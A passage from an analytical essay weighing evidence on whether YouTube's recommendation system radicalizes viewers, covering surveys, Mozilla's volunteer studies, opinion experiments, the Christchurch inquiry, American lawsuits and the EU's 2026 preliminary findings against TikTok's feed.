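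The survey of attitudes can't rule out the influence of earlier recommendations, because it came before the viewing in the study but more than six years after YouTube began ranking by watch time. If researchers had surveyed Cain in 2016, they would have found a man with right-wing views who chose to watch right-wing videos, and missed the late 2014 recommendation that, by Roose's account, started him watching them.

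Chen and colleagues acknowledge that recommendations may have introduced some people to such channels and increased their resentment before the 2018 survey. Dartmouth, where Nyhan works, also reported the researchers' caution that the findings don't exonerate YouTube.

Some evidence suggests that these attitudes are hard to change. When the researchers asked about racial resentment again in 2020, the answers had a correlation of 0.92 with those from 2018 (1 would be a perfect match). The correlation for hostile sexism was 0.79. People who scored higher than others in 2018 mostly still did in 2020. This could be because the attitudes are long-standing, or because they changed before 2018 and then settled.

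The Nielsen panel offers a partial answer because it covers the years before the demotion. If recommendations had been bringing in large numbers of lasting converts, the far-right audience should have grown in 2017 and 2018, but it shrank slightly. Recruits could still have replaced people who left. The panel starts in 2016, four years after the change to watch time, and it records the page before each video, not how someone first discovered a channel. If a person found a host through a recommendation and later returned through the host's own website, those later visits would count as outside traffic.

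The 2020 data alone can't rule out that recommendations influenced viewers earlier, but that possibility isn't evidence that they did. YouTube's records of how subscribers first reached each channel would help a great deal in answering the question.

### What volunteers regretted

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, asked people to report videos they wished they hadn't seen. For *YouTube Regrets* (2021), 37,380 volunteers installed a browser extension, and 1,662 of them sent in 3,362 reports between July 2020 and May 2021. Mozilla deliberately left "regret" undefined.

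Recommendations had led volunteers to 71 percent of the videos they reported. Mozilla presents this as evidence that the algorithm is the problem, but YouTube had said that recommendations supplied about 70 percent of all watch time. If the volunteers relied on recommendations as much as other viewers did, one would expect roughly 71 percent even if recommended videos were no worse than others.

The better comparison is the rate of reports per 10,000 videos watched, which was 13.9 for recommendations and 9.6 for searches. The rate for recommendations was about 45 percent higher, though Mozilla rounds this to 40. People choose what to search for, so they would probably regret fewer of the results under any recommender. The participants had also joined a campaign about YouTube's algorithm, which may have made them more willing to report the videos it recommended.

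Most of the reported videos were not extreme. Research assistants at the University of Exeter reviewed about a third of the reports and judged that 12.2 percent of the videos either shouldn't be on YouTube or shouldn't be recommended. Misinformation was the largest category. Where Mozilla knew what a volunteer had watched beforehand, 43.3 percent of the regretted recommendations were unrelated to it. One person went from an Art Garfunkel music video to a video accusing a presidential debate moderator of Democratic ties. This supports the complaint that YouTube shows people political videos they didn't ask for, but it doesn't fit a gradual progression from mild videos to extreme ones.

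The rate of regrets was 60 percent higher in countries where English isn't the main language, at 17.5 per 10,000 compared with 11.0. English-speaking markets were the first to get YouTube's system for demoting borderline content, which might explain some of the gap. But Brazil, Germany and France had the highest rates, and they were among the first non-English-speaking countries to get the system. It may have worked less well in other languages, or people in those countries may have been more willing to file reports.

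Volunteers' reports are good evidence that YouTube recommended particular videos to people who didn't want them. They can't show how often this happens to the public, because people who install a tool for reporting bad videos aren't typical viewers. They are even less suited to detecting radicalization, because someone who comes to believe a conspiracy theory has no reason to regret the video that introduced it.

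### Whether viewers can refuse recommendations

A second study, Mozilla's 2022 report *Does This Button Work?*, tested whether people could get rid of recommendations they disliked. Its 22,722 volunteers used an extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. According to Popular Science's *Clicking ‘dislike’ on YouTube probably doesn’t do much to customize your feed*, the button sent YouTube one of four signals, depending on the volunteer's group. In a control group, it did nothing. Reviewers then compared about 40,000 pairs of videos to see whether YouTube still recommended videos like those people had rejected.

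| Signal sent to YouTube | Rate of unwanted recommendations |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Dislike | 35% |
| Not interested | 35% |
| Remove from watch history | 28% |
| Don't recommend channel | 22% |

Tubefilter published these rates as shares of participants, but Mozilla's *Quantitative study* explains that they are shares of the video pairs in each group. Everyone in the study volunteered, including the control group, so self-selection matters much less here than in the 2021 reports. The differences are good evidence that YouTube's controls had some effect for people like these volunteers, but also that even the most effective one left more than half of the unwanted recommendations in place.

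YouTube replied that its controls don't filter out entire topics or viewpoints because that could create echo chambers, 9to5Google reported. That aim is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with Mohan's suggestion that people replace the word "algorithm" with "audience", since viewers who told YouTube directly what they didn't want often got more of it. However, the study measured how similar recommendations were to a rejected video, not how extreme they were, so repeated unwanted cooking videos would count the same as repeated conspiracy theory videos.

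### Experiments on a copy of YouTube

To find out whether recommendations change opinions, researchers need to vary the recommendations and hold everything else constant. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* describes four experiments that Naijia Liu and colleagues ran this way between 2021 and 2024, on a site they built to resemble YouTube. They recruited 8,883 Americans. One experiment was about gun control and the other three were about the minimum wage.

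In the first three experiments, participants answered questions about the issue, came back a week later, and watched up to five videos. After each one, they chose the next from four real YouTube recommendations. Some people got a balanced list with two videos from each side, while others got a slanted list with three from the same side as the video they had just watched and one from the other. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, and moderates started with one from a randomly chosen side. Everyone then answered the questions again.

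The slanted lists led liberals to choose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than the balanced lists did, and conservatives to choose conservative videos 12 points more often. With either type of list, people also chose videos from their own side 4 to 5 points more often than they would have by chance.

Opinions, scored from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), hardly moved. Most effects were too small to distinguish from zero. In the third experiment, slanted lists moved conservatives 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 to the right. The experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, so they would probably have found any large shift.

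The slanted lists were a weaker treatment than they sound. Someone who starts with a liberal video and picks at random has a 75 percent chance of choosing another liberal one. But one pick in four switches sides, and the next list then leans the other way, so the chance of a liberal video falls to 62.5, 56 and 53 percent over the remaining choices. The average is about 62 percent, only 12 points above the balanced list, which amounts to about half a video over four choices. So Liu and colleagues were mostly testing whether watching half a video more from one side changes people's views on gun control or the minimum wage.

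When moderates started with a conservative video instead of a liberal one and then got slanted recommendations, their viewing changed more, and their opinions did shift slightly. The experiments could therefore detect persuasion when the difference in viewing was larger.

The fourth experiment tested a rabbit hole directly. The researchers gave 1,032 people fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed constant in extremity or became more extreme. The increasing sequences had no detectable effect compared with the constant ones. The researchers also found that, in the real recommendations they had collected, extreme videos led on average to slightly milder ones. This matches what YouTube officials told Roose about their internal tests, though the collected recommendations were not based on anyone's viewing history.

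Participants spent an average of 23 minutes on the site, which is long for an experiment on persuasion but very short compared with two years of heavy viewing. The researchers avoided subjects such as white nationalism and vaccines for ethical reasons, so the results may not apply to the topics that worry critics most. The researchers also can't rule out strong effects on a small number of susceptible people. But the experiments are evidence against the broadest version of Tufekci's claim, that YouTube was radicalizing people on nearly every subject.

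Liu and colleagues cite a longer experiment by Haroon and colleagues with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users. Nudges got people to watch more balanced news but had no detectable effect on their attitudes. Results may differ on other platforms. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes a field experiment in which researchers rearranged the feeds of 1,256 X users and found an effect on political hostility.

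### Following the same people for months

Sarmad Chandio and Rishab Nithyanand of the University of Iowa looked at a longer period in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, from March 2026. They surveyed 1,100 Americans in August 2021 and again a year later, and collected their YouTube histories for the months in between. They asked whether participants would support a group that broke the law or used violence for their views on subjects such as abortion, race and vaccines. Each person answered about two subjects, and the researchers used whichever score had risen more.

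By this measure, the average participant became more extreme by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale. That rise may not be real, because the measure uses only the larger of each person's changes on two subjects. If everyone's answers on each subject went up or down by one point at random, the average change on each subject would be zero, but the larger change would be +1 for three people in four and −1 for the rest, an average rise of half a point.

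The researchers labeled people "more extreme" if their score rose by more than about 1.45 points. Among those who had watched at least 50 videos, they compared the 52 people with this label to 286 labeled "unchanged". Some of the 52 probably became more willing to support violence, but others may only have answered differently on a different day.

The videos that the "more extreme" group watched contained 6.8 percent more angry language and 13 percent more language about grievance. However, the group's exposure to both fell over the year, whereas simple escalation would have increased it.

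Chandio and Nithyanand also identified 34 channels that this group watched unusually often. They found nearly 40 percent more anger in those channels' videos than in videos from 203 channels that the group watched less than expected. But news channels, including CNN, MSNBC and Fox, made up 70 percent of the first set and 34 percent of the second, which had more entertainment, such as *The Kelly Clarkson Show*. Much of the difference in anger may therefore come from comparing news with entertainment.

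The researchers used Granger tests to find out whether uploaders led viewers or followed them. These tests check whether the amount of angry language in new videos helps predict the amount in the videos people watch a few days later, beyond what their earlier viewing already predicts. For the "more extreme" group, anger in new videos predicted anger in later viewing, and anger in viewing also predicted anger in later uploads. A loop like this would link the supply and demand in Munger and Phillips's account.

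The evidence for it is weak. The researchers report 24 such tests, 6 of them statistically significant, and for each test they chose the time lag that gave the strongest result. The war in Ukraine and the fight over abortion could also have made new videos angrier and led people to watch angrier videos within days of each other. The researchers acknowledge that the tests don't establish causes, and the study has no data on recommendations.

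*How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) offers better evidence that videos can change opinions. Chmel, Kim and colleagues followed 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 from August 2024 to January 2025 and encouraged some of them to follow five creators on YouTube, TikTok or Instagram. Some creators made mostly political videos with a progressive slant, others made mostly lifestyle videos with occasional progressive messages, and a third set avoided politics. The researchers assigned people at random and paid some of them $20 for each of nine quizzes if they could answer questions about the videos.

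People in the quiz groups watched about 11 to 15 videos from each creator, or 55 to 75 in all. Around the election, those who followed either kind of progressive creator held policy views about a tenth of a standard deviation more liberal than those who followed the non-political ones, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile. In January they were still about 10 percentage points more likely to direct donations to liberal causes over conservative ones.

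The lifestyle creators had about as much effect as the political ones despite making far fewer political videos, and participants rated them more trustworthy. That suggests how a host like Molyneux could influence someone who came for the self-help. But Chmel and colleagues tested the effect of following a creator for months, not the effect of YouTube recommending one, and the
 views involved were ordinary liberal ones.

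People paid to follow the non-political creators became more conservative, which explains part of the gap between them and the other groups. The quizzes had increased participants' overall use of social media by about 10 percent, at a time when right-leaning content was doing well, and the researchers think this extra exposure is the most likely explanation. If they are right, simply spending more time on these platforms shifted people's politics. The result may be relevant to ordinary feeds, but it doesn't separate the effects of YouTube from those of TikTok and Instagram, or recommended videos from those people chose themselves.

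## What counts as proof of harm from an optimized metric

Two people can accept every audit and panel study of YouTube and still disagree about whether its recommender did harm, because they may be judging it by different standards. The dispute mixes four questions:

1. Does the system show people more harmful material than some baseline would?
2. Does it show them more than they would have chosen for themselves?
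3. Does it badly harm a few people, whatever it does for everyone else?
4. Did the company know of a risk and fail to test for it?

One imaginary video site with a million viewers can get a different verdict on each.

| Comparison | Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| With a plain list of popular videos | 2% of recommendations are extreme, against 1% of the list | The recommender doubles exposure |
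| With viewers' own choices | 3% of what they find by search and subscription is extreme | The recommender's share is a third lower |
| Among the most affected | 100 people get feeds that are 60% extreme, and 10 of them come to support violence | A few people suffer serious harm |
| With what managers knew | An engineer proposed measuring this, and they refused | The company didn't look |

The 100 people add only 0.006 percentage points to the site's average, so anyone comparing averages would miss them.

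Researchers can compare a recommender with a random draw from the catalogue, a popularity list, a feed of subscriptions or an account with no history. None of these baselines is neutral, because each implies a view of what the site should have done instead. The most useful baseline is probably one the company could have adopted. YouTube's recommender after January 2019 is a good example, because the company ran the site with borderline videos demoted.

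Comparing recommendations with a viewer's own choices treats those choices as the standard. By that standard, a site that recommended exactly what each viewer would have picked would do no harm, even to a depressed teenager who kept picking videos about self-harm. People who think a company owes such a viewer something better will reject the comparison, however well researchers carry it out.

Documents and testimony are the main evidence of what a company knew. In YouTube's case, they include Zunger's rejected proposal and Goodrow's statement that his team measured the effect of everything on watch time. A company can be careless without causing harm, like a drug maker whose untested pill happens to be safe, and it can also test carefully and still hurt people.

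### How much harm a study can miss

Suppose a harm affects a fraction p of a site's users. The chance that a random sample of n users includes no cases is (1 − p)^n. Researchers commonly reject a rate if it would produce a result like that less than 5 percent of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives, very nearly,

p = 3 / n

Finding no cases in a panel of 1,200 users, about the size of the 2020 browser-extension study, is good evidence that the harm affects fewer than 1 user in 400 (0.25 percent). On a site with two billion users, roughly YouTube's scale, 1 in 400 would be 5 million people.

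A rate of 1 in 10,000 would be 200,000 people, but about 89 percent of such panels would include none of them. Researchers would need a panel of about 30,000 to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one.

These limits are optimistic because they assume a random sample in which researchers recognize every case. If researchers recognized only half the cases, the limit for a panel of 1,200 would double to 0.5 percent. Committed white nationalists may also be less willing than other people to let academics record their browsing. The Nielsen panel had 309,813 YouTube visitors, enough to include about 31 cases at a rate of 1 in 10,000, but Nielsen's record of the pages they opened doesn't show what they believed.

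Some people also become extremists without YouTube's influence. If 3 users in 10,000 would do so anyway, and the recommender raised this to 4, an experiment would need about 550,000 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Few academics could afford that, but YouTube could assign 1 percent of its users, or 20 million people, to each group. It would still have to survey them to find out what they believed. If only 2 percent answered, as on the platform Christakopoulou and colleagues studied, each group would yield 400,000 answers, which is fewer than the experiment needs, and all would come from people who chose to respond.

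None of this is evidence that rare harm occurred. The figure of 200,000 people comes from a rate chosen for illustration, and a panel with no cases is equally consistent with a true rate of zero. Studies can miss rare benefits in the same way. If recommendations drew 1 viewer in 10,000 into extremism and another 1 in 10,000 out of it, the average wouldn't change, and someone would still have to decide whether 200,000 people leaving extremism makes up for the same number joining.

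### The Christchurch inquiry

A detailed study of one person might reveal a rare harm that surveys are too small to detect. On March 15, 2019, an Australian gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. The government's Royal Commission of Inquiry investigated his life for 18 months and interviewed him.

He told the commissioners that he rarely commented on extreme right-wing sites and that YouTube was a far more significant source of information and inspiration. The Royal Commission of Inquiry found the evidence it had seen consistent with this. It concluded that far-right material on YouTube and elsewhere may have contributed to the attack, and that it was "plausible to conclude that it did". But it also gave weight to his personality, his political beliefs, his isolation, and money from his father that let him live without working.

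The commissioners' report establishes that the gunman spent a lot of time watching far-right videos on YouTube, but not whether he found them through recommendations, searches or links from other extremists. He had removed the hard drive from his computer, and nobody has found it. The commissioners had no doubt that he had done much more online than they could reconstruct. Their terms of reference also barred them from investigating media platforms.

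In *Decision of Coroner B Windley as to Scope of Issues for Inquiry* (2022), Coroner Brigitte Windley wrote that she could examine a platform's conduct only if evidence clearly linked it to the deaths. She thought no one could ever say more than that some combination of online influences may have contributed, along with the attacker's upbringing, family, schooling and travels. On the evidence so far, YouTube had not played a decisive role, and nothing suggested that the attack would have been avoided without it.

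RNZ's *Christchurch gunman's racist views traced to when he was 12* dates the gunman's racism to a few years before YouTube existed. It also reports that the Royal Commission saw his travels as the backdrop to his radicalization and attributed the radicalization itself to consuming far-right material in isolation. His early racism is compatible with this later radicalization, since a boy with racist opinions is still far from being a mass murderer, and something must explain the change.

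The Royal Commission had not explored the Christchurch attacker's online activity between 2014 and 2017, when his beliefs seem to have become much more intense. Coroner Windley therefore agreed to investigate whether that activity had played a "material role", a lower standard than a decisive role. The period overlaps with YouTube's pursuit of a billion hours of watch time a day, so a record of what YouTube recommended to him would be unusually valuable. But Windley left algorithms out of the initial inquiry, to be considered only if evidence first tied his online activity to his radicalization. That order is reasonable for a coroner, though what YouTube recommended to him might be part of that evidence.

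Coroner Windley's 2022 decision only set the scope of the inquest. The second phase, on how the Christchurch mosque attacker got his guns, opened in October 2024 and was later adjourned before it finished, according to RNZ's *Christchurch mosque attack terrorist can be called as inquest witness* (2025). RNZ (2026) reported that in March 2026 some of the victims' families were appealing the ruling that let Windley call him as a witness.

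Other researchers had challenged the emphasis on YouTube. A team of four searched 4chan's politics board for anonymous posts that matched the gunman's travels, personal details and habitual grammatical errors. In The Conversation's *Christchurch terrorist discussed attacks online a year before carrying them out*, they report that he was calling for attacks on places of worship by 2015, and that in 2018 he wrote on the same board that he had a plan to stop the presence of mosques in New Zealand. They concluded that the 4chan community was crucial to his radicalization. Massey University's *Are Royal Commissions of Inquiry fit for purpose?*, an opinion piece, calls the gap between their findings and the official report embarrassingly large.

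If the identification is correct, the commissioners trusted his account of his own habits too much. But his 4chan posts don't show that YouTube mattered less than he said. Only the viewer and YouTube can see a record of what he watched, so a search of 4chan's public posts would miss it.

The case shows that someone who watched a lot of far-right YouTube went on to commit mass murder. It doesn't show how often such viewers turn violent, because nobody knows how many people watched the same videos and hurt no one. It also can't show what he would have done without the recommender. His complete viewing history would help a great deal by showing how he reached each video, but the recommender's effect on him would still be a matter of judgment.

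### What outsiders can and cannot obtain

YouTube is in a much better position than outsiders to answer these questions. It can run randomized experiments on millions of people, and it has records of its recommendations that they lack. It has published some results for watch time and satisfaction, but not the internal tests its officials described to Kevin Roose.

YouTube also changes its recommendation system faster than outside researchers can publish studies of it. The study that copied real viewing histories appeared about a year after its bots ran, while YouTube changed its handling of borderline videos more than 30 times in 2019. By the time a careful study comes out, YouTube can truthfully reply that the system has changed, and researchers can no longer test the old one.

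Many researchers collect data through YouTube's API, which lets a program request information without opening web pages. Until 2023 the API also supplied a list of "related videos", an imperfect guide to what the recommender might suggest. In *Forgetful by Design?*, Rieder, Padilla and Coromina (2025) tested the API's search function, which is still available. Starting in April 2024, they ran the same eleven searches, on subjects from the war in Ukraine to obesity, every week for six months. The function returns at most 500 results per search, so they searched separately for each day's videos.

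For popular subjects, the searches found around 450 videos for each of the most recent 20 days, about 130 for each of the 40 days before that, and 20 or fewer for earlier days. Most of the missing videos were still on YouTube. The effect is clear in the searches for videos about the June 2024 European Parliament elections, which all covered the same month of uploads.

| Date of search | Videos found | Videos that matched keywords |
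|---|---|---|
| June 10 | 8,354 | 2,105 |
| July 15 | 3,035 | 1,246 |
| August 19 | 635 | 500 |
| October 28 | 610 | 485 |

Someone who didn't know about this pattern and searched in June and again in August could easily have mistaken the 92 percent fall for a mass deletion or a policy change. Even among the ten most-viewed videos in the first search, only five still appeared in the results by August.

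Repeating a search soon afterward doesn't reproduce the results either. A search for "mukbang", videos of people eating large meals, returned 2,407 videos. A week later, the same search for the same upload dates returned 775 of those and 1,510 others. *On YouTube Search API Use in Research* (2025) reports another audit of the search function, and Rieder and colleagues interpret its results as showing that the function randomizes what it returns.

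Researchers can reduce the problem by searching early and often. Ten consecutive searches for "chatgpt" videos from a single day found 773, while the first search alone found 456. But even a perfect search function wouldn't show whose homepage the videos appeared on, which is what researchers most need to know about a recommender. Audits can recover some of this information, but Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand warn in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* that drawing specific conclusions from audits takes many design decisions, each with its own drawbacks.

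The European Union's Digital Services Act, which came into force in 2022, gives researchers a legal claim to better data. Article 40(12) covers information already public on a large platform. Article 40(4) lets researchers vetted by a national regulator (Ireland's, in YouTube's case) request internal data to study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections or fundamental rights. Rieder and colleagues judge the search function inadequate under Article 40(4), although Article 40(12) seems the closer fit for public videos.

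Detailed rules for Article 40(4) took effect in October 2025. They list A/B test results as an example of what researchers may request, so in principle outsiders can now ask for the results of experiments that YouTube did not publish in 2019. A platform can object that disclosure would endanger its security or its trade secrets. Researchers also can't get YouTube's recommendation logs from 2016 if the company has deleted them, or results on whether its recommender changed people's politics if it never tested that.

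### American lawsuits over extremist killings

In two prominent American lawsuits linking YouTube to mass killings, the judges ruled without weighing evidence about the site's recommendations. Both cases involved Section 230, a 1996 law that generally stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post.

*Gonzalez v. Google* arose from the November 2015 attacks in Paris, in which the Islamic State killed Nohemi Gonzalez, a 23-year-old American student. Her family argued that YouTube had aided the group by recommending its videos. In May 2023 the Supreme Court declined to decide whether Section 230 covers recommendations, a question many people had expected it to settle, because it thought the family had little if any claim. It sent the case back to the lower court.

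The Court gave its reasons in *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a similar case decided the same day. To be liable for aiding a terrorist attack, a company must have consciously and culpably taken part in it. The justices described the platforms' algorithms as "agnostic" about content, matching Islamic State videos to interested users just as they matched any other video. The 2016 watch-time score likewise made no distinction between a conspiracy video and a piano lesson. Critics saw this lack of distinction as the problem, but it helped the defense in an aiding-and-abetting case. Even good evidence that recommendations had radicalized people would not, by itself, have met the Court's standard.

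In May 2022 a white gunman killed ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Survivors and victims' families sued several internet companies, including YouTube's owner, arguing that the platforms were defective products, designed to addict users, and had fed the gunman racist material. A trial judge let the cases proceed in March 2024, but in July 2025 a state appeals court voted three to two to dismiss the claims against the platforms.

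The majority held that Section 230 protects a company that uses an algorithm to recommend other people's posts. It added that if the recommendations were the company's own speech, the First Amendment would protect them. The two dissenters saw it as a product design case because the companies had chosen to target individuals with whatever would keep them watching. Two dissents give the losing side a right to appeal to New York's highest court.

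The majority also separated addiction from radicalization. In its view, the families were really complaining about white supremacist content, because compulsive social media use doesn't by itself lead someone to commit mass murder, and a suit over addiction alone would have failed to prove causation. The distinction seems right in general, since a person can watch cooking videos compulsively for years without changing any political opinion, or become a committed conspiracy theorist on half an hour a day. But heavy use may expose a person to more extreme material, so the two can be connected in a particular case.

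Families who did reach trial would also usually have to show that YouTube's conduct more likely than not caused the harm, which is the usual standard in American civil cases. In the earlier example, 3 users in 10,000 become extremists anyway and the recommender raises the number to 4. Among two billion users there would be 800,000 extremists, 200,000 of them because of the recommender, so the chance that it made the difference for any one of them would be 25 percent. If all 800,000 cases went to court with nothing but these statistics, every plaintiff would lose. American courts have applied similar reasoning to toxic chemicals, sometimes requiring evidence that exposure at least doubled the risk.

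If one person's records showed that they had never looked for extreme videos, received dozens of unrequested recommendations for them, and changed soon afterward, a jury could reasonably put the chance that the recommendations caused the change well above half. But the company would hold most of those records, and plaintiffs can generally demand them only if their case survives a motion to dismiss.

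### The Los Angeles verdict

The plaintiff in the 2026 Los Angeles trial got further because her lawyers sued over features such as autoplay rather than over what other people had posted. Under California's standard jury instructions, a "substantial factor" is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it doesn't have to be the only cause. So jurors could find against YouTube even if they thought other parts of her life had also hurt her. Windley, by contrast, saw the many other influences on the Christchurch gunman as a reason to doubt that anyone could isolate a single platform's role.

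The verdict is evidence that a jury can hold a company responsible for how it keeps people's attention. It isn't evidence about radicalization, and because it concerns one person, it doesn't show how often YouTube's design harms people. YouTube's appeal could still overturn the verdict.

### Europe's case against TikTok

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform can break the law by assessing a risk badly, even if nobody proves that the risk led to a particular injury. Article 34 requires the largest platforms to diligently assess the risks that their design creates, and Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). The question for regulators is then close to whether the company knew of a danger and failed to test for it.

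On November 6, 2026, the European Commission applied these rules to a recommender. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, it objects to what it calls the rabbit hole effect, in which the feed shows people more and more of a subject that interests them. The videos at issue concern sadness, isolation and body image. As in Le Merrer's study, they don't have to become more extreme. The alleged harm is to mental health, and the findings don't address political radicalization.

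Investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and followed TikTok's own rules. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that they analyzed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, and obtained internal documents and data. An official said the investigators had enough information without the exact algorithm. They found that TikTok's efforts to vary the feed were ineffective, that refreshing it helped only briefly, and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. TikTok had already identified some of these risks in its own assessments, which makes it harder for the company to say it could not have foreseen them.

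The findings are preliminary. TikTok can examine the evidence and reply, and if the European Commission confirms the breach, it can fine the company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. Officials are keeping their testing methods secret so that platforms can't tailor their systems to pass. The secrecy is understandable, but it means other researchers can't check the Commission's tests, just as they can't check YouTube's. A standard based on risk could also penalize a company for a danger that turns out to be small.

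Martin describes another case that shows how hard it is to test for harm responsibly. Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old American, took his own life in February 2022 after TikTok showed him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Bloomberg reported that an internal review found he had been in a control group, about 10 percent of users, from which TikTok had withheld a change meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. His death alone can't show that the change would have saved him, but comparing the groups could show whether it protected people in general. Researchers have wanted this kind of experiment from YouTube. But the more reason a company has to think a safeguard works, the harder it is to justify withholding it from millions of people to measure its effect.

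The European Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users explicitly ask for instead of signals such as how long they watch. In September 2026 it also proposed the KIDS Act, which would bar platforms from recommending videos to children based solely on engagement. Officials said they were looking beyond TikTok but wouldn't discuss other companies. YouTube already combines engagement with predicted survey ratings, so the act might require few changes from it. That would depend largely on whether regulators count those predictions as engagement, since YouTube bases them partly on what people watch.
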